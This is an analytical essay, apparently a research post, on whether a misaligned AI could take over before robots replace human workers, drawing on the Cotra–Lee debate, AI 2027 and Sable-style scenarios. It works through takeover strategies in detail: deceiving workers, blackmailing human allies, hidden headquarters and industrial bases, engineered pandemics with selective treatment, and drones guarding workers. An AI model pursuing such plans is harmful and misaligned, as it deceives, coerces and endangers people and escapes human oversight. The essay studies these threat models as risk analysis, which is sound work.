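Lee doubted that the number of people needed could fall to thousands while robots still required human help. Robots might do 99% of many jobs, he argued, but somebody has to be there for the rest, and the work is scattered over mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces around the world. If the AIs need a mineral from a particular mine in Chile, a person has to be at that mine. He didn't know whether the total would be millions or hundreds of millions.

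The number of people still needed depends heavily on where the remaining work is. As an invented example, suppose the stack needs 50 million workers today and robots take over 99% of every job. The remaining work would fill 500,000 jobs if people could do it all in one place. But if it is spread over 200,000 sites that each need someone present around the clock, it takes about 840,000 people working 40 hours a week. If robots did 99.9% of the work, 50,000 people would be enough in one place, but the 200,000 sites would still need 840,000, and that number would fall only as whole sites stopped needing anyone present.

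Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised the related problem that companies have a strong incentive to automate chipmaking, but the stack also uses thousands of ordinary parts whose makers have much less to gain. Cotra answered both points by appealing to general-purpose robots. She compared physical work with mental work. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with specialised methods. Coding, conversation and essay writing came later and more or less together, after companies trained models on a very broad range of material. If robots develop the same way, a robot that can maintain a power plant could probably also deal with an unfamiliar fault at a mine, and nobody would have to automate each task separately.

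Lee expects companies in an ordinary market to automate 95% to 99% of a job and stop, because automating the last few per cent would not pay for itself. For most tasks, bolting a simple robot to the floor and hiring a person to bring it parts is cheaper than buying a robot that can walk. This is a good reason to doubt that competition alone would make AI self-sufficient. It is less of an obstacle to an AI that already directs investment, as Agent-5 does in the special economic zones. Such an AI could pay extra to replace the last worker at a site so that it no longer depended on people. It could also redesign products to use fewer materials from fewer places, which would reduce the number of sites.

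### Know-how that nobody has written down

Robots with good hands would still need workers' know-how. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and much of this *tacit knowledge* exists only in their heads. Lee sees similar situations throughout the economy. Almost a quarter of data centre staff, for instance, could retire over the next decade (Cawley, 2026, *Almost a quarter of data center staff could retire*), taking some of their knowledge with them.

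Cotra gave two answers. Companies may train AIs on this knowledge before it matters, because automating a chip worker's job is profitable. Or AIs may become so good at learning that they don't need that training. When something unexpected happened, they would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questioned how profitable the automation would be. Replacing the staff of a chip factory saves their wages, but it may not make the factory run much faster. Cotra and Collier replied that the profit would come from building more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most advanced chips, already can't supply as many as AI companies want, and it is hard to find trained people for new plants in America. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that the real bottleneck might be passing on Taiwanese expertise. If he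 is right, the knowledge is harder to capture than Cotra hopes, but companies also have more reason to try to capture it.

Lee's thought experiment is also harder than the problem a hidden AI would face, because his experts vanish without warning. A misaligned AI planning to do without the experts could choose the date and question them for years beforehand. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 directs workers through augmented-reality glasses, which could also let it watch everything they do with their hands, including things they would never think to write down.

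Rare faults would be the hardest to learn about. If a machine develops a certain fault once in ten years on average, an AI that watches it for two years has about an 18% chance of seeing anyone fix it. This hardly matters for a common type of machine, because a hundred of them would produce about twenty such faults in the same two years. It matters more for one-of-a-kind equipment, and an AI that kills everyone after a short robot build-up would have to work out many of those repairs for itself.

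## Takeover while the AI still depends on human workers

Cotra guesses that AIs need tens of millions of people today. If so, an AI that killed everyone now would soon stop running, and one that intended to survive human extinction would need robots first. It may not need them to take over, however. Governments rule the farmers and electricians they depend on, and an AI that kept its workers alive and obedient could control the world years before robots were ready to replace them.

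Dependence also protects only the people the AI depends on. Suppose its production stack needs 50 million workers, and each of them needs four other people, such as farmers, nurses and family. The total is 250 million, or about 3% of humanity. An AI that could choose who survived might let the other 97% die and still keep its data centres running. In practice, it would have reason to keep many more people alive, because nobody has a list of the 250 million and Lee thinks the workers alone could number in the hundreds of millions.

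### Allies, threats and a headquarters

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and AIs that enslaved people would still have human workers.

He supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the developer could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, all with the skills of well-paid remote workers, and their earnings could pay for more computers and more copies.

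These AIs have no bodies, and people could switch off their servers. Karnofsky's answer is an "AI headquarters", a property where AIs can safely run servers and factories. Human allies would buy or rent it, so on paper it would belong to people. The AIs could recruit these allies by deceiving or blackmailing them, or by honestly promising to treat them well once AIs are in charge. The AIs could also make a deal with a government, or defend some territory with military drones they already operate.

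In Karnofsky's account, the AIs' headquarters builds some robots, and people who may not know what they are helping with manufacture others that the AIs can later seize. But he also describes AIs infiltrating computer systems until they can disable most other people's equipment, which requires no robots. He expects the headquarters to become dangerous enough that governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Everyone could then see that its AIs wanted autonomy, well before those AIs could defeat the rest of the world.

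Karnofsky focuses mostly on how AIs would win and says little about who would run the mines and power plants afterwards. The AIs' human allies and unwitting employees would most likely do this work, at least at first.

The researcher Carl Shulman described similar methods in a podcast interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023). An AI could threaten mutual destruction with biological weapons, seize physical infrastructure through cyberattacks, build mechanical armies, or offer technology to countries that collaborate with it.

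An AI that carried out the threat would destroy its own workforce, which makes the threat less believable. Nuclear powers have faced the same problem for decades, yet other countries still take their threats seriously. The threat would be most believable from an AI that people were about to shut down, since it would have little left to lose. An AI could avoid the problem by collaborating with a country, which would bring its own miners, electricians and police. That country's government may think of the arrangement as an alliance rather than a surrender.

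### Stories in which the attack comes before the robots

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give a longer account of an early attack in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. SuperSummary's study guide to the book retells the story of Sable, an AI that a company called Galvanic trains and sells to businesses.

Sable steals a copy of itself and obtains 2,000 AI chips to run it on. It wants to become smarter, but it has the same trouble with alignment that humans have. Further training would change its goals, and it doesn't understand itself well enough to make the improvements by hand, so it is not yet a superintelligence when it attacks. It spends about five months earning money, recruiting people and sabotaging rival AI projects. Waiting is dangerous because some military laboratories remain out of its reach, and one of them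 might produce a competitor. At this point a human intermediary has put Sable's robots in a remote barn, and Sable still needs human infrastructure.

So Sable looks for a way to weaken humanity without breaking that infrastructure. It causes a pandemic of a disease that only an AI can treat, one patient at a time, which lets it choose whom to save. People respond by devoting every AI chip in the world to running Sable's public version. After six months, 10% of humanity is dead, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. A year later the illness comes back, and factories start making humanoid robots to replace the people who die. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings, rapidly becomes superintelligent and builds molecular machines that make both people and robots unnecessary,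 after which the remaining humans die.

In *AI 2027*, the AI can kill people because it already has robots. In this story, the killing comes first and creates the demand for robots. Sable never moves openly against people while it still needs them, and for about two years it serves as their doctor while secretly killing them.

A rough calculation shows how much Sable's need for robots depends on its control over who recovers. The world has about 3.6 billion workers, so a disease that killed 10% of them at random would leave 360 million jobs empty. At a million robots a month, the rate AI 2027 gives for the end of 2028, filling those jobs one for one would take 30 years. But if the AI production stack needs 50 million workers and loses 10% of them, Sable would need only five million robots, which would take five months to build. It would need even fewer if it treated the stack's workers first.

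On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose the Sable story because it was plausible and easy to write, and that it shows one of many routes to the same end. They don't offer it as a forecast. The story describes a coherent attack before the robots arrive, which is enough to refute a claim that such an attack is impossible. But it is weak evidence that the attack would work, because in it an AI that is not yet superintelligent has to deceive the world's doctors, governments and AI researchers for years.

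In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), an AI called U3 attacks after it becomes superintelligent. U3 secretly controls its developer's computers, sabotages safety work and spreads copies of itself to rival countries and unsupervised networks. It uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, then releases biological weapons that cause a global collapse. Human collaborators and industrial bases that U3 prepared in secret let it outpace what is left of the world's governments. It eventually confines the few survivors to environments it manages.

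U3 gives up most of the industry that Sable tries to preserve. It can do without that industry because it only has to outgrow its remaining opponents. Suppose its bases start with 1% of the world's pre-war industrial capacity and the surviving governments keep 10%. If the bases double their capacity every year and the governments' capacity does not grow, U3 overtakes them in a little over three years. If the governments keep 80%, U3 needs more than six years, and the governments have far more resources to find and destroy the bases.

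The bases also need far fewer people than today's AI industry, because they support fewer AIs and can put off making new chips. But the collaborators, and whatever machines they have, must keep the power and cooling running from the first day of the collapse without outside suppliers. Clymer's AI can attack before the whole production stack is self-sufficient only if a small part of the stack is already close to self-sufficient.

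| Account | When the AI attacks | Who does the physical work afterwards | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | After self-sufficiency | Robots | Almost all die at once |
| Sable | Before superintelligence and before large numbers of robots | Surviving people, joined by humanoid robots | 10% die within six months of the outbreak, the rest over years |
| Clymer | After superintelligence, with hidden industrial bases ready | Human collaborators and the machines in the bases | A few survive in confinement |
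| Cold Takes | Once AIs have a secure headquarters and enough force | Human allies, unwitting employees and robots | AIs kill, enslave or contain them |

### Cameras and earpieces

In these accounts, most of the people who work for the AI don't need to know that they do. In AI 2027, the AI coaches factory builders through their phones and glasses. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that such a worker, whom he called a "moist robot", could start out knowing nothing about construction. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis of how AI could speed up physical production, also puts AI-directed human labour first, before fully autonomous robot factories.

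Some readers of AI 2027 have asked why its AIs care so much about humanoid robots when the world already has billions of people who can follow instructions. One answer is that a superintelligence could control a robot's hands directly, and would get better work from it than from a person following directions. It could also move robots between jobs at will, without housing or paying them. These are good reasons for an AI to want robots eventually, but they don't show that it couldn't rule without them.

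An AI can tell a novice which valve to close, but even with the best coaching he would need time to practise before he could weld as well as an experienced welder. An AI that relied on human labour would therefore have to keep many of today's skilled workers in their jobs. Coaching would help most with work that needs a lot of knowledge but little dexterity, such as tracing a fault through a cooling system.

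In her debate with Lee, Cotra imagined a thousand unskilled people keeping an AI population going, wearing head cameras and earpieces through which the AI directs them, while millions of robots do the rest of the work. Lee, who is much more sceptical about robots than Cotra, agreed that an AI could run a whole society this way if the people were willing. He thought this might become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. During that time, AI might be able to govern through human workers but not replace them.

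However, he didn't accept the figure of a thousand. He said that if so few bodies were enough, the AI could manage with humanoid robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. He thought a society of this kind would need tens of millions of people, and that they wouldn't put up with it, or at least he hoped not.

### Would people put up with it?

Human workers could refuse to serve a misaligned AI only if they knew what was happening. In AI 2027, the workers in the special economic zones are well paid and their governments approve of the AI, so the work looks to them like a good job with unusually close supervision. Humans have already lost control by then, but the workers see no reason to refuse.

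Lee's objection becomes much stronger after the AI moves openly, because people would know about the takeover. Even then, each worker would have to decide separately whether to stop working. Someone who walks out of a power plant may lose his wages and his family's electricity without weakening the AI, unless many others walk out too. If the AI also runs the phone networks and food deliveries, it can make organising difficult and reward those who stay. Occupying armies have kept mines and railways running with workers who hated the occupation, though they lost a good deal of output to go-slows and sabotage.

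Sabotage requires fewer workers to act together than a strike does, and the danger from it grows with the number of people at each site. Suppose the production stack has 50 million workers spread evenly over 200,000 sites, 250 at each, and one worker in a hundred is willing to wreck something. About 92% of sites would have at least one saboteur. If automation cut the staff to four people per site, only about 4% would. Most saboteurs might do little damage before the AI noticed, but some sites make parts that nobody else makes, so damage there could disrupt production elsewhere.

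An AI that depends on tens of millions of people therefore has good reason to do as Sable does and avoid an open takeover. Lee's objection is strong against scenarios in which machines openly rule an unautomated economy, but much weaker against those in which people believe the AI is working for them. Such an AI would still have to keep up the deception for as long as it needs those people, and waiting is risky for it.

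### Drones that guard workers

An AI might also replace soldiers before it replaces workers. An armed drone has to fly and hit something, which takes far less dexterity than most repairs. Lee wrote that few if any robots can fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers. A reader of his newsletter, Understanding AI, quoted this back to him and suggested that governments might ban robots able to do such work, so that computers would always need people to maintain them. If governments enforced it, the ban would make it much harder for an AI to keep running after killing everyone, but it wouldn't cover armed drones.

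The best evidence for this route concerns production. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Ukraine makes several million drones a year, up from what he guessed was a few hundred at the start of the war. He gave this as an example of what motivated, ordinary people can build without superintelligence. If output went from 300 to three million in three years, it doubled about every two and a half to three months. Three million drones would be one for every 17 people in a stack that needs 50 million workers.

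Drones would also let an AI use force without relying on soldiers' obedience. Human rulers have often fallen when their soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. The AI wouldn't have to build all the drones itself. Karnofsky expects that AIs may already be operating many drones and other military equipment by the time they turn against people, because armies will have found this useful.

But somebody has to make the drones, charge them and load them with ammunition. Until robots can do this, the AI would need a loyal or deceived minority of the people under guard to do it. Force can also make people turn up for work more easily than it can make them work carefully. A technician at gunpoint may replace a server as ordered but not mention an odd noise from the pump beside it. The AI can check much of the work through cameras and sensors, but no one has run a modern chip industry this way. The production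 figures make an army of drones believable, but there is much less evidence that it could hold an advanced economy together for years.

### Self-replicating machines

An AI might escape its dependence on people without building a robot workforce. Cotra found it plausible that self-sufficiency would come first from small self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. A superintelligence would develop them by directing people and robots in laboratories. The machines could gather their own energy and materials, as plants do, and later build larger things. She said it was hard to set a very low upper bound on the probability of this. Lee accepted that enough clever AIs would probably find something that worked, but he thought it might take a new paradigm and decades.

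Living things are the strongest evidence that self-copying machines are physically possible. Kokotajlo points out that grass doubles every few weeks on sunlight and a little water, and that algae double within hours. He treats these rates as an upper limit on how fast a robot economy could conceivably grow, and he doesn't expect it to start that fast. Grass doesn't make computer chips, though, and a self-copying machine is only useful to an AI if it can be made to build or power computers as well.

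Sable's machines are at the optimistic end. In about a week, Sable develops tiny factories better than those in living cells, and the machines that follow can double as often as once an hour. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares call the technologies speculative but their best guess at what physics allows. They are more confident that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits than about which machines it would use. They note that researchers are already trying to make artificial versions of ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins.

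The build-up time depends heavily on how fast the machines double. Growing from one gram to a million tonnes takes about 40 doublings. At one doubling an hour, that is less than two days. At one every three weeks, roughly as fast as grass grows, it is more than two years, which is no faster than the robot build-up in AI 2027. The AI would also need time for research before it could make the first gram.

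People disagree mainly about how long that research would take. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a more intelligent researcher learns more from each experiment and designs faster ones, and that Sable can run many quick experiments in parallel at molecular scale. Sceptics reply that chemistry has to be tested in the laboratory, where reactions and failures take time no matter who plans the experiments. Nobody has built a self-replicating machine of this kind from scratch, so there is no record of progress to extrapolate. Living cells show that such machines are possible, but give little evidence about whether an AI could build one in a week or in thirty years.

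An AI on this route would still need laboratory staff during the research, along with everyone who keeps its computers running. If the research succeeded, the number of people the AI needed could fall from millions to none without the long period of partial automation that robots would require, and counting humanoid robots would then give no warning of the change.

### Christiano's three years

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Under his definition, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells 2026), AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do today, and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely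 that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if humanity could not keep its environment habitable. But a takeover by this definition could leave everyone alive, and it does not require robots.

Paul Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview, he gives one-in-three odds that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If both figures cover the same twelve months, they imply that such an AI, if it existed, would have roughly a 30% chance of taking over in that time. This figure is rough because the 10% may allow for a slowdown, and the AI might take over later.

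*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises how Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen. A group of AI agents gains control of the company that made them and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies then take control of the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the American government, plausibly within six to twelve months. Building a robot workforce takes longer than that even in AI 2027. So if Christiano's fastest scenario came true, people would almost certainly still be running the mines and power plants.

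The scenario is coherent even if the AIs depend on human workers. The American military also depends on millions of workers, and no single one of them can stop it, though enough of them acting together could. Christiano's forecast therefore assumes that people would fail to act together against the AIs, which is easier to believe if the AIs control the networks people would have to use to organise.

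The assumption is harder to defend beyond the United States. Overthrowing one government would not give AIs lasting control over the world while other countries still had their own nuclear weapons, power stations and data centres. The AIs would also have to win over, deter or subvert those governments while human workers could still turn off the power.

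## How long it could take to build enough robots

An AI that wants to stop depending on human workers has to replace them. In *AI 2027* this takes one to two years. Some other forecasters expect it to take ten years and others fifty, partly because they are answering different questions.

### The case for two years

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his group started with how fast economies have changed when governments badly wanted them to, especially during the Second World War, and then guessed that superintelligent managers could do the same about five times faster.

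The best-known wartime case is Willow Run, a bomber factory that the American government asked Ford to build. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber an hour, as Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He attributes this speed to nearly unlimited money, government backing, talented managers and Ford's experience of building and staffing factories. He expects a superintelligence to have all of these. He also expects that investors would be eager to pay and that factories would be easy to get, since OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all the American car companies except Tesla combined.

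Kokotajlo bases the factor of five on differences between people. He notes that the best industrialists build factories much faster than good ones, who are much faster than average ones. If people were close to a physical limit, the best would be bunched together near it, so this spread suggests there is room to go faster. He supposes that Elon Musk is twice as fast as other leading industrialists and that a superintelligence would be at least twice as fast as Musk, and so at least four times as fast as the others. His overall guess is five times.

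Alexander's account of Willow Run weakens this argument, because the factory already had talented people in charge. If they were as good as Musk, only the last factor of two applies, which cuts three years to eighteen months rather than seven months. Alexander describes the scenario as cutting three years to one. He remains sceptical of even that, though he admits that he can object only on "vague heuristics".

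The scenario's robot makers would start with car plants. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing about 1,500 kg each. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes that converted plants could produce half that total weight in robots of 80 kg, or about 840 million robots a year. AI 2027's rate at the end of 2028, a million robots a month, would take only 1.4% of this capacity. The world therefore has plenty of heavy industry for the scenario's robots, although the calculation leaves out the delicate robot parts that cars don't have.

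Kokotajlo would use the capacity to make not only humanoids but also mining and construction robots, self-driving vehicles, machine tools and ore-processing equipment, so that together they could build more factories.

### Land, supply chains and politics

Douthat doubted the speed of the robot buildout more than its eventual outcome. Even if an AI knew how to build a factory full of plumbing robots, he told Kokotajlo, it would need land and supply chains, and people would still control both. He had written about zoning disputes, and he would bet on five to ten years from when the AI found the best design to when "tons and tons of factories" were making the robots. That estimate doesn't include the time the AI would spend on the design.

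Kokotajlo called this a reasonable view but expected things to go substantially faster, because the special economic zones would remove the red tape. He asked Douthat to imagine a president whose AIs forecast, with excellent supporting research, that they could transform the economy in one year instead of ten if he lifted regulations. Because China would face the same choice, Kokotajlo thinks the president would lift them.

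According to this reply, ten years is the right estimate if the president does nothing, so the two men disagree mostly about politics. In AI 2027, an arms race that the AIs encourage makes the build-up fast. A government that felt less threatened might let planning disputes proceed at their usual pace. Kokotajlo thinks the profits would attract a lot of investment even without a rival. He accepts that international regulation could slow the build-up, but he doesn't expect any.

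The 80,000 Hours interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, pressed him on lobbying, regulation and people's slowness to adopt new technology. He answered that these would slow things down "enormously", which is why he expects the transformation to take as long as a year. Wartime economies faced the same obstacles, so he thinks his base rate already includes them. To change his mind, someone would have to find a specific bottleneck that a superintelligence couldn't work around, such as a shortage of some mineral. He looked into several suggestions and found none that came close to meeting that standard.

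This is a good answer to general complaints about red tape, but it is less convincing about the product. Ford was mass-producing a bomber that already flew, whereas nobody has yet built a robot that can do most of a worker's job.

### Robots in late 2026

The number of humanoid robots is growing quickly, though estimates vary. Epoch AI estimates that about 16,000 were produced in 2025. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports counts of 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, 78% of them supplied by China, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026).

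Chinese industry bodies report higher figures than IDC. One claims over 30,000 robots from Chinese makers alone, and another claims over 40,000, or 97% of the world total. Rounding can't explain differences this large, and the bodies have an interest in high numbers. But even IDC's figure is more than five times its own count for the first half of 2025.

It is harder to tell how much work the robots do. According to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026), the industry report behind the 40,000 figure describes a move from small trials to routine use at scale. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) describes much more modest use, with robots at work on "trial factory lines". At the Beijing conference where the report came out, humanoids sorted smartphones on a conveyor belt and demonstrated an inspection of power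 equipment. These are real jobs, but a robot that can do them at a conference may still need an engineer nearby during a full shift.

Four months earlier, Epoch AI found that most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing. It therefore considers the growth of humanoids an unreliable guide to what would happen if they became useful, and considers the growth of four-legged robots a better one. Makers produced about 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, mainly for inspection, security and surveillance, and output has been doubling every ten months.

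Ordinary industrial robots are far more common, but their number is growing far more slowly. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 11% more than the year before, bringing the total in operation to five million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China accounted for 354,000 of the 2025 installations. The federation expects the Chinese market to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). At the rate AI 2027 gives for the end of 2028, its zones would build as many robots in about eighteen days as the whole world installed in 2025.

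We can use these figures to test the fivefold guess. At the pace IDC found, the world ships about 50,000 humanoids a year, and a million a month is 240 times that rate. Epoch AI collected growth rates from wartime production, and the last column of the table below shows how long output would take to grow 240-fold at each rate.

| Wartime case | Growth in output per year | Years to grow 240-fold |
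|---|---|---|
| American synthetic rubber | 4.65 times | 3.6 |
| American tanks | 4.47 times | 3.7 |
| American fighter planes | 2.8 times | 5.3 |
| Soviet tanks | 1.91 times | 8.5 |

People working at a wartime pace would therefore need roughly four to nine years, close to Douthat's estimate. A superintelligence would have to be about four to nine times as fast to do it in one year, and Kokotajlo's guess of five falls within that range. The task is easier if most of the million robots are not humanoids. Output would then have to grow only 20-fold from 600,000 industrial robots a year, which would take a little under three years at the fighter-plane rate.

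### Skill and touch

Lee and Cotra disagree about what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra thinks inadequate AI limits them more than inadequate hardware does, as she believes it did with self-driving cars. If she is right, a superintelligence would remove the largest obstacle almost at once, because it would by definition be very good at learning. Kokotajlo imagines today's Tesla Optimus prototype connected to a data centre full of superintelligences, which steer its arms to weld one part, screw in another and move on to the next job.

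Human engineers have a harder time because they lack data. According to *Android Dreams* (2025), a scenario by someone who worked on Optimus and at Dyna Robotics, the largest collection of robot actions is less than 0.01% the size of the internet text that language models learned from. A model can attempt a maths problem billions of times, but a robot in the real world is too slow for that. Some companies have people operate robots by remote control and train a model to imitate them. In the scenario, this works for narrow tasks, such as folding hotel towels, but not for construction or healthcare.

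The last few errors can also take a long time to fix. Lee recalls that ten years ago Waymo's driving software already handled 99% of cases correctly, but it was very hard to predict when the software would reach 99.99%. The superintelligence Kokotajlo describes should need far fewer examples than Waymo did. He told Douthat that it could run simulations and might also learn more from each real experiment. Learning to control a robot is probably the stage that intelligence shortens most.

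Even a very capable AI can't learn from data it never receives. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that human touch is too rich for robots' sensors to record. Clara Collier, who summarised his argument in the debate between Cotra and Lee, said that the training data for human dexterity might therefore not exist. Lee similarly said that dancing is fairly easy for robots because it is mostly physics, but that picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force.

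Collier also reported one reply, that a robot doesn't need human senses. A camera on a self-driving car can't do everything an eye can, but lidar and radar make up for it. A robot's hand might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared. Epoch AI adds that software has often compensated for crude hardware. For example, the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Kokotajlo points out that planes have been useful for a century, even though they still can't repair themselves as birds can.

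These replies are strong for warehouses and light factory work, where most of the early demand would be. They are weaker for the jobs an AI would need done to be self-sufficient. Someone who repairs a chip-making machine may have to feel for a loose connector behind a panel, and better software might not be enough to let a robot with a simple gripper do the same. A superintelligence could redesign the machine or the robot's hand, but it would then have to build and test the new version.

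Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is mainly cost, which mass production should bring down. If not, researchers still have to discover how to build one. More intelligence would help in both cases, but nobody can say how much it would help in the second.

### Wear and repair

Lee contrasts the durable human body with a robot prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days.

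Lee's favourite example is a delivery robot, which is much simpler than a humanoid. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, which were boxes on wheels that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough. He suspects that unreliable parts, the cost of people to maintain them, and thin profits together slowed their spread.

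Thin profits would not stop an AI that wanted robots for its own reasons. Such an AI could also accept machines that wore out after a year, though it would still need to know roughly when they would fail.

A superintelligence could find the cause of a fault from fewer examples and design a better part the same day, but it would have more trouble learning how the part ages. Running a thousand robots for a month provides 83 robot-years of experience, enough to reveal many random faults, but none of the robots is more than a month old. If a joint usually fails in its second year, a month-long test won't reveal the problem. Engineers speed up such tests with heat, heavy loads and constant use, and a superintelligence would presumably do this better. Even so, an AI that builds most of its robots in one year will have very few old ones to learn from. It could compensate with spare parts and extra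 robots, but making them would take more factory capacity.

### Factories and gears

The time it takes to build or convert factories limits how soon the first wave of production can start. Epoch AI estimates that a company with unlimited money could build a robot factory in China in six to nine months. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months to go from groundbreaking to trial production. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but converting an existing car plant can take as little as six to ten months. At today's best speed, a superintelligence that had one year to reach a million robots a month would therefore spend most of that year on the first conversions.

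Finding enough workers is less of a problem than it sounds. Epoch AI estimates that the world would need about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas to make ten million humanoids a year. About 40,000 people could build the factories, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. An AI could recruit that many from displaced workers and coach them through their phones.

The cost also looks manageable. The parts of a Chinese humanoid cost about $35,000 in 2025, and Bank of America expects this to fall below $17,000 by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). Parts for twelve million robots a year would cost about $420 billion at the 2025 price and about $200 billion at the price expected for 2030. Kokotajlo expects investors who have already profited from superintelligence to be willing to spend a trillion dollars.

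The scarcest parts are *reducers*, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If robot makers bought the world's entire output of the two scarcest types, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Each hand on Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, the motorised units that move its joints. If hands this dexterous became common, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

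Reducers are still not the kind of bottleneck Kokotajlo asked his critics to find. Manufacturers make them to tolerances of micrometres, not nanometres, and don't need clean rooms. Epoch AI thinks a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

Epoch AI estimates how many humanoids could be built each year by the end of 2030 if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and ordinary people ran the expansion. It considers 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require unusual luck. AI 2027's rate of 12 million a year is slightly above the plausible range, and the scenario reaches it in one year instead of three. The scenario's superintelligence therefore has to work about three times as fast as people could, which is less than Kokotajlo's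 guess of five. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out robots that help build other robots, which would also speed up production.

Even at a million robots a month, building enough of them could take months or years, depending on how much work each one does. Suppose the AI production stack needs 50 million workers, and robot output starts at that rate and doubles every year. A robot that works 80% of the hours in a week puts in as much time as 3.4 people on 40-hour weeks, so about 15 million robots could do the work, and building them would take about eleven months. If slowness and breakdowns mean that each robot replaces only one person, the AI needs 50 million robots, which would take about two years. A billion robots, the upper end of the range Lee mentions, would take almost six years. These times leave out replacements for robots that wear out. Reliability could therefore affect the date of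 self-sufficiency as much as the number of factories.

### Putting the robots to work

Once the robots exist, someone has to install them in mines, power grids and chip factories. Lee compares this to Waymo, which has working self-driving technology but needs years to spread it to most taxis, because it must build vehicles and get regulators' approval. In Android Dreams, fitting robots into a customer's operations takes as long as solving the AI problem, and automating a single job takes months. By 2030 in that scenario, the leading American company in robots for simple tasks has only a little over 100,000 of them at work.

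AI 2027 avoids much of this by building new industry in the zones instead of replacing workers one site at a time. As they grow, the zones stockpile huge quantities of robotic mining equipment and solar panels for when the human economy can no longer meet their needs. Alexander accepts that the zones can't do everything and expects human workers at existing car plants in ordinary cities to build the first robots.

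A superintelligence could speed up the installation of robots by preparing thousands of sites at once. Chip factories would still be particularly slow because they rely so much on tacit knowledge. The AI could also open a mine only as fast as the mine's owner and the local government allowed, though it might persuade them to move faster. Some institutions may demand that robots be safer than people, as they do with self-driving cars, and a public backlash could lead to bans on robots in many jobs. The pace of installation therefore depends on people's trust in the AI more than the pace of any earlier stage does.

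The stages can overlap, but even a little unavoidable waiting can make the total much longer. Suppose people would need ten years for the whole build-up, and a superintelligence does everything except the waiting five times faster. If half a year of that is waiting that nobody can shorten, such as tests of ageing parts, the build-up takes 2.4 years. If three years are waiting, it takes 4.4 years. A two-year build-up is possible only if intelligence can speed up almost everything, or if people would have needed much less than ten years.

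### Forecasts of different things

| Forecast | What it dates | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | A million new robots a month | End of 2028, one year after superintelligence |
| Douthat | Very large numbers of factories making robot plumbers | 5 to 10 years after a superintelligence has the design |
| Epoch AI | 5 to 10 million humanoids a year | Plausible by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027 |
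| Bank of America, in Fortune | 1.2 million humanoids shipped in a year | 2030 |
| Cotra, in Cotra and Lee | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Less than 10% within 20 years, median about 50 years |
| Android Dreams | AI-controlled robots producing half of the world's GDP | 2045 |

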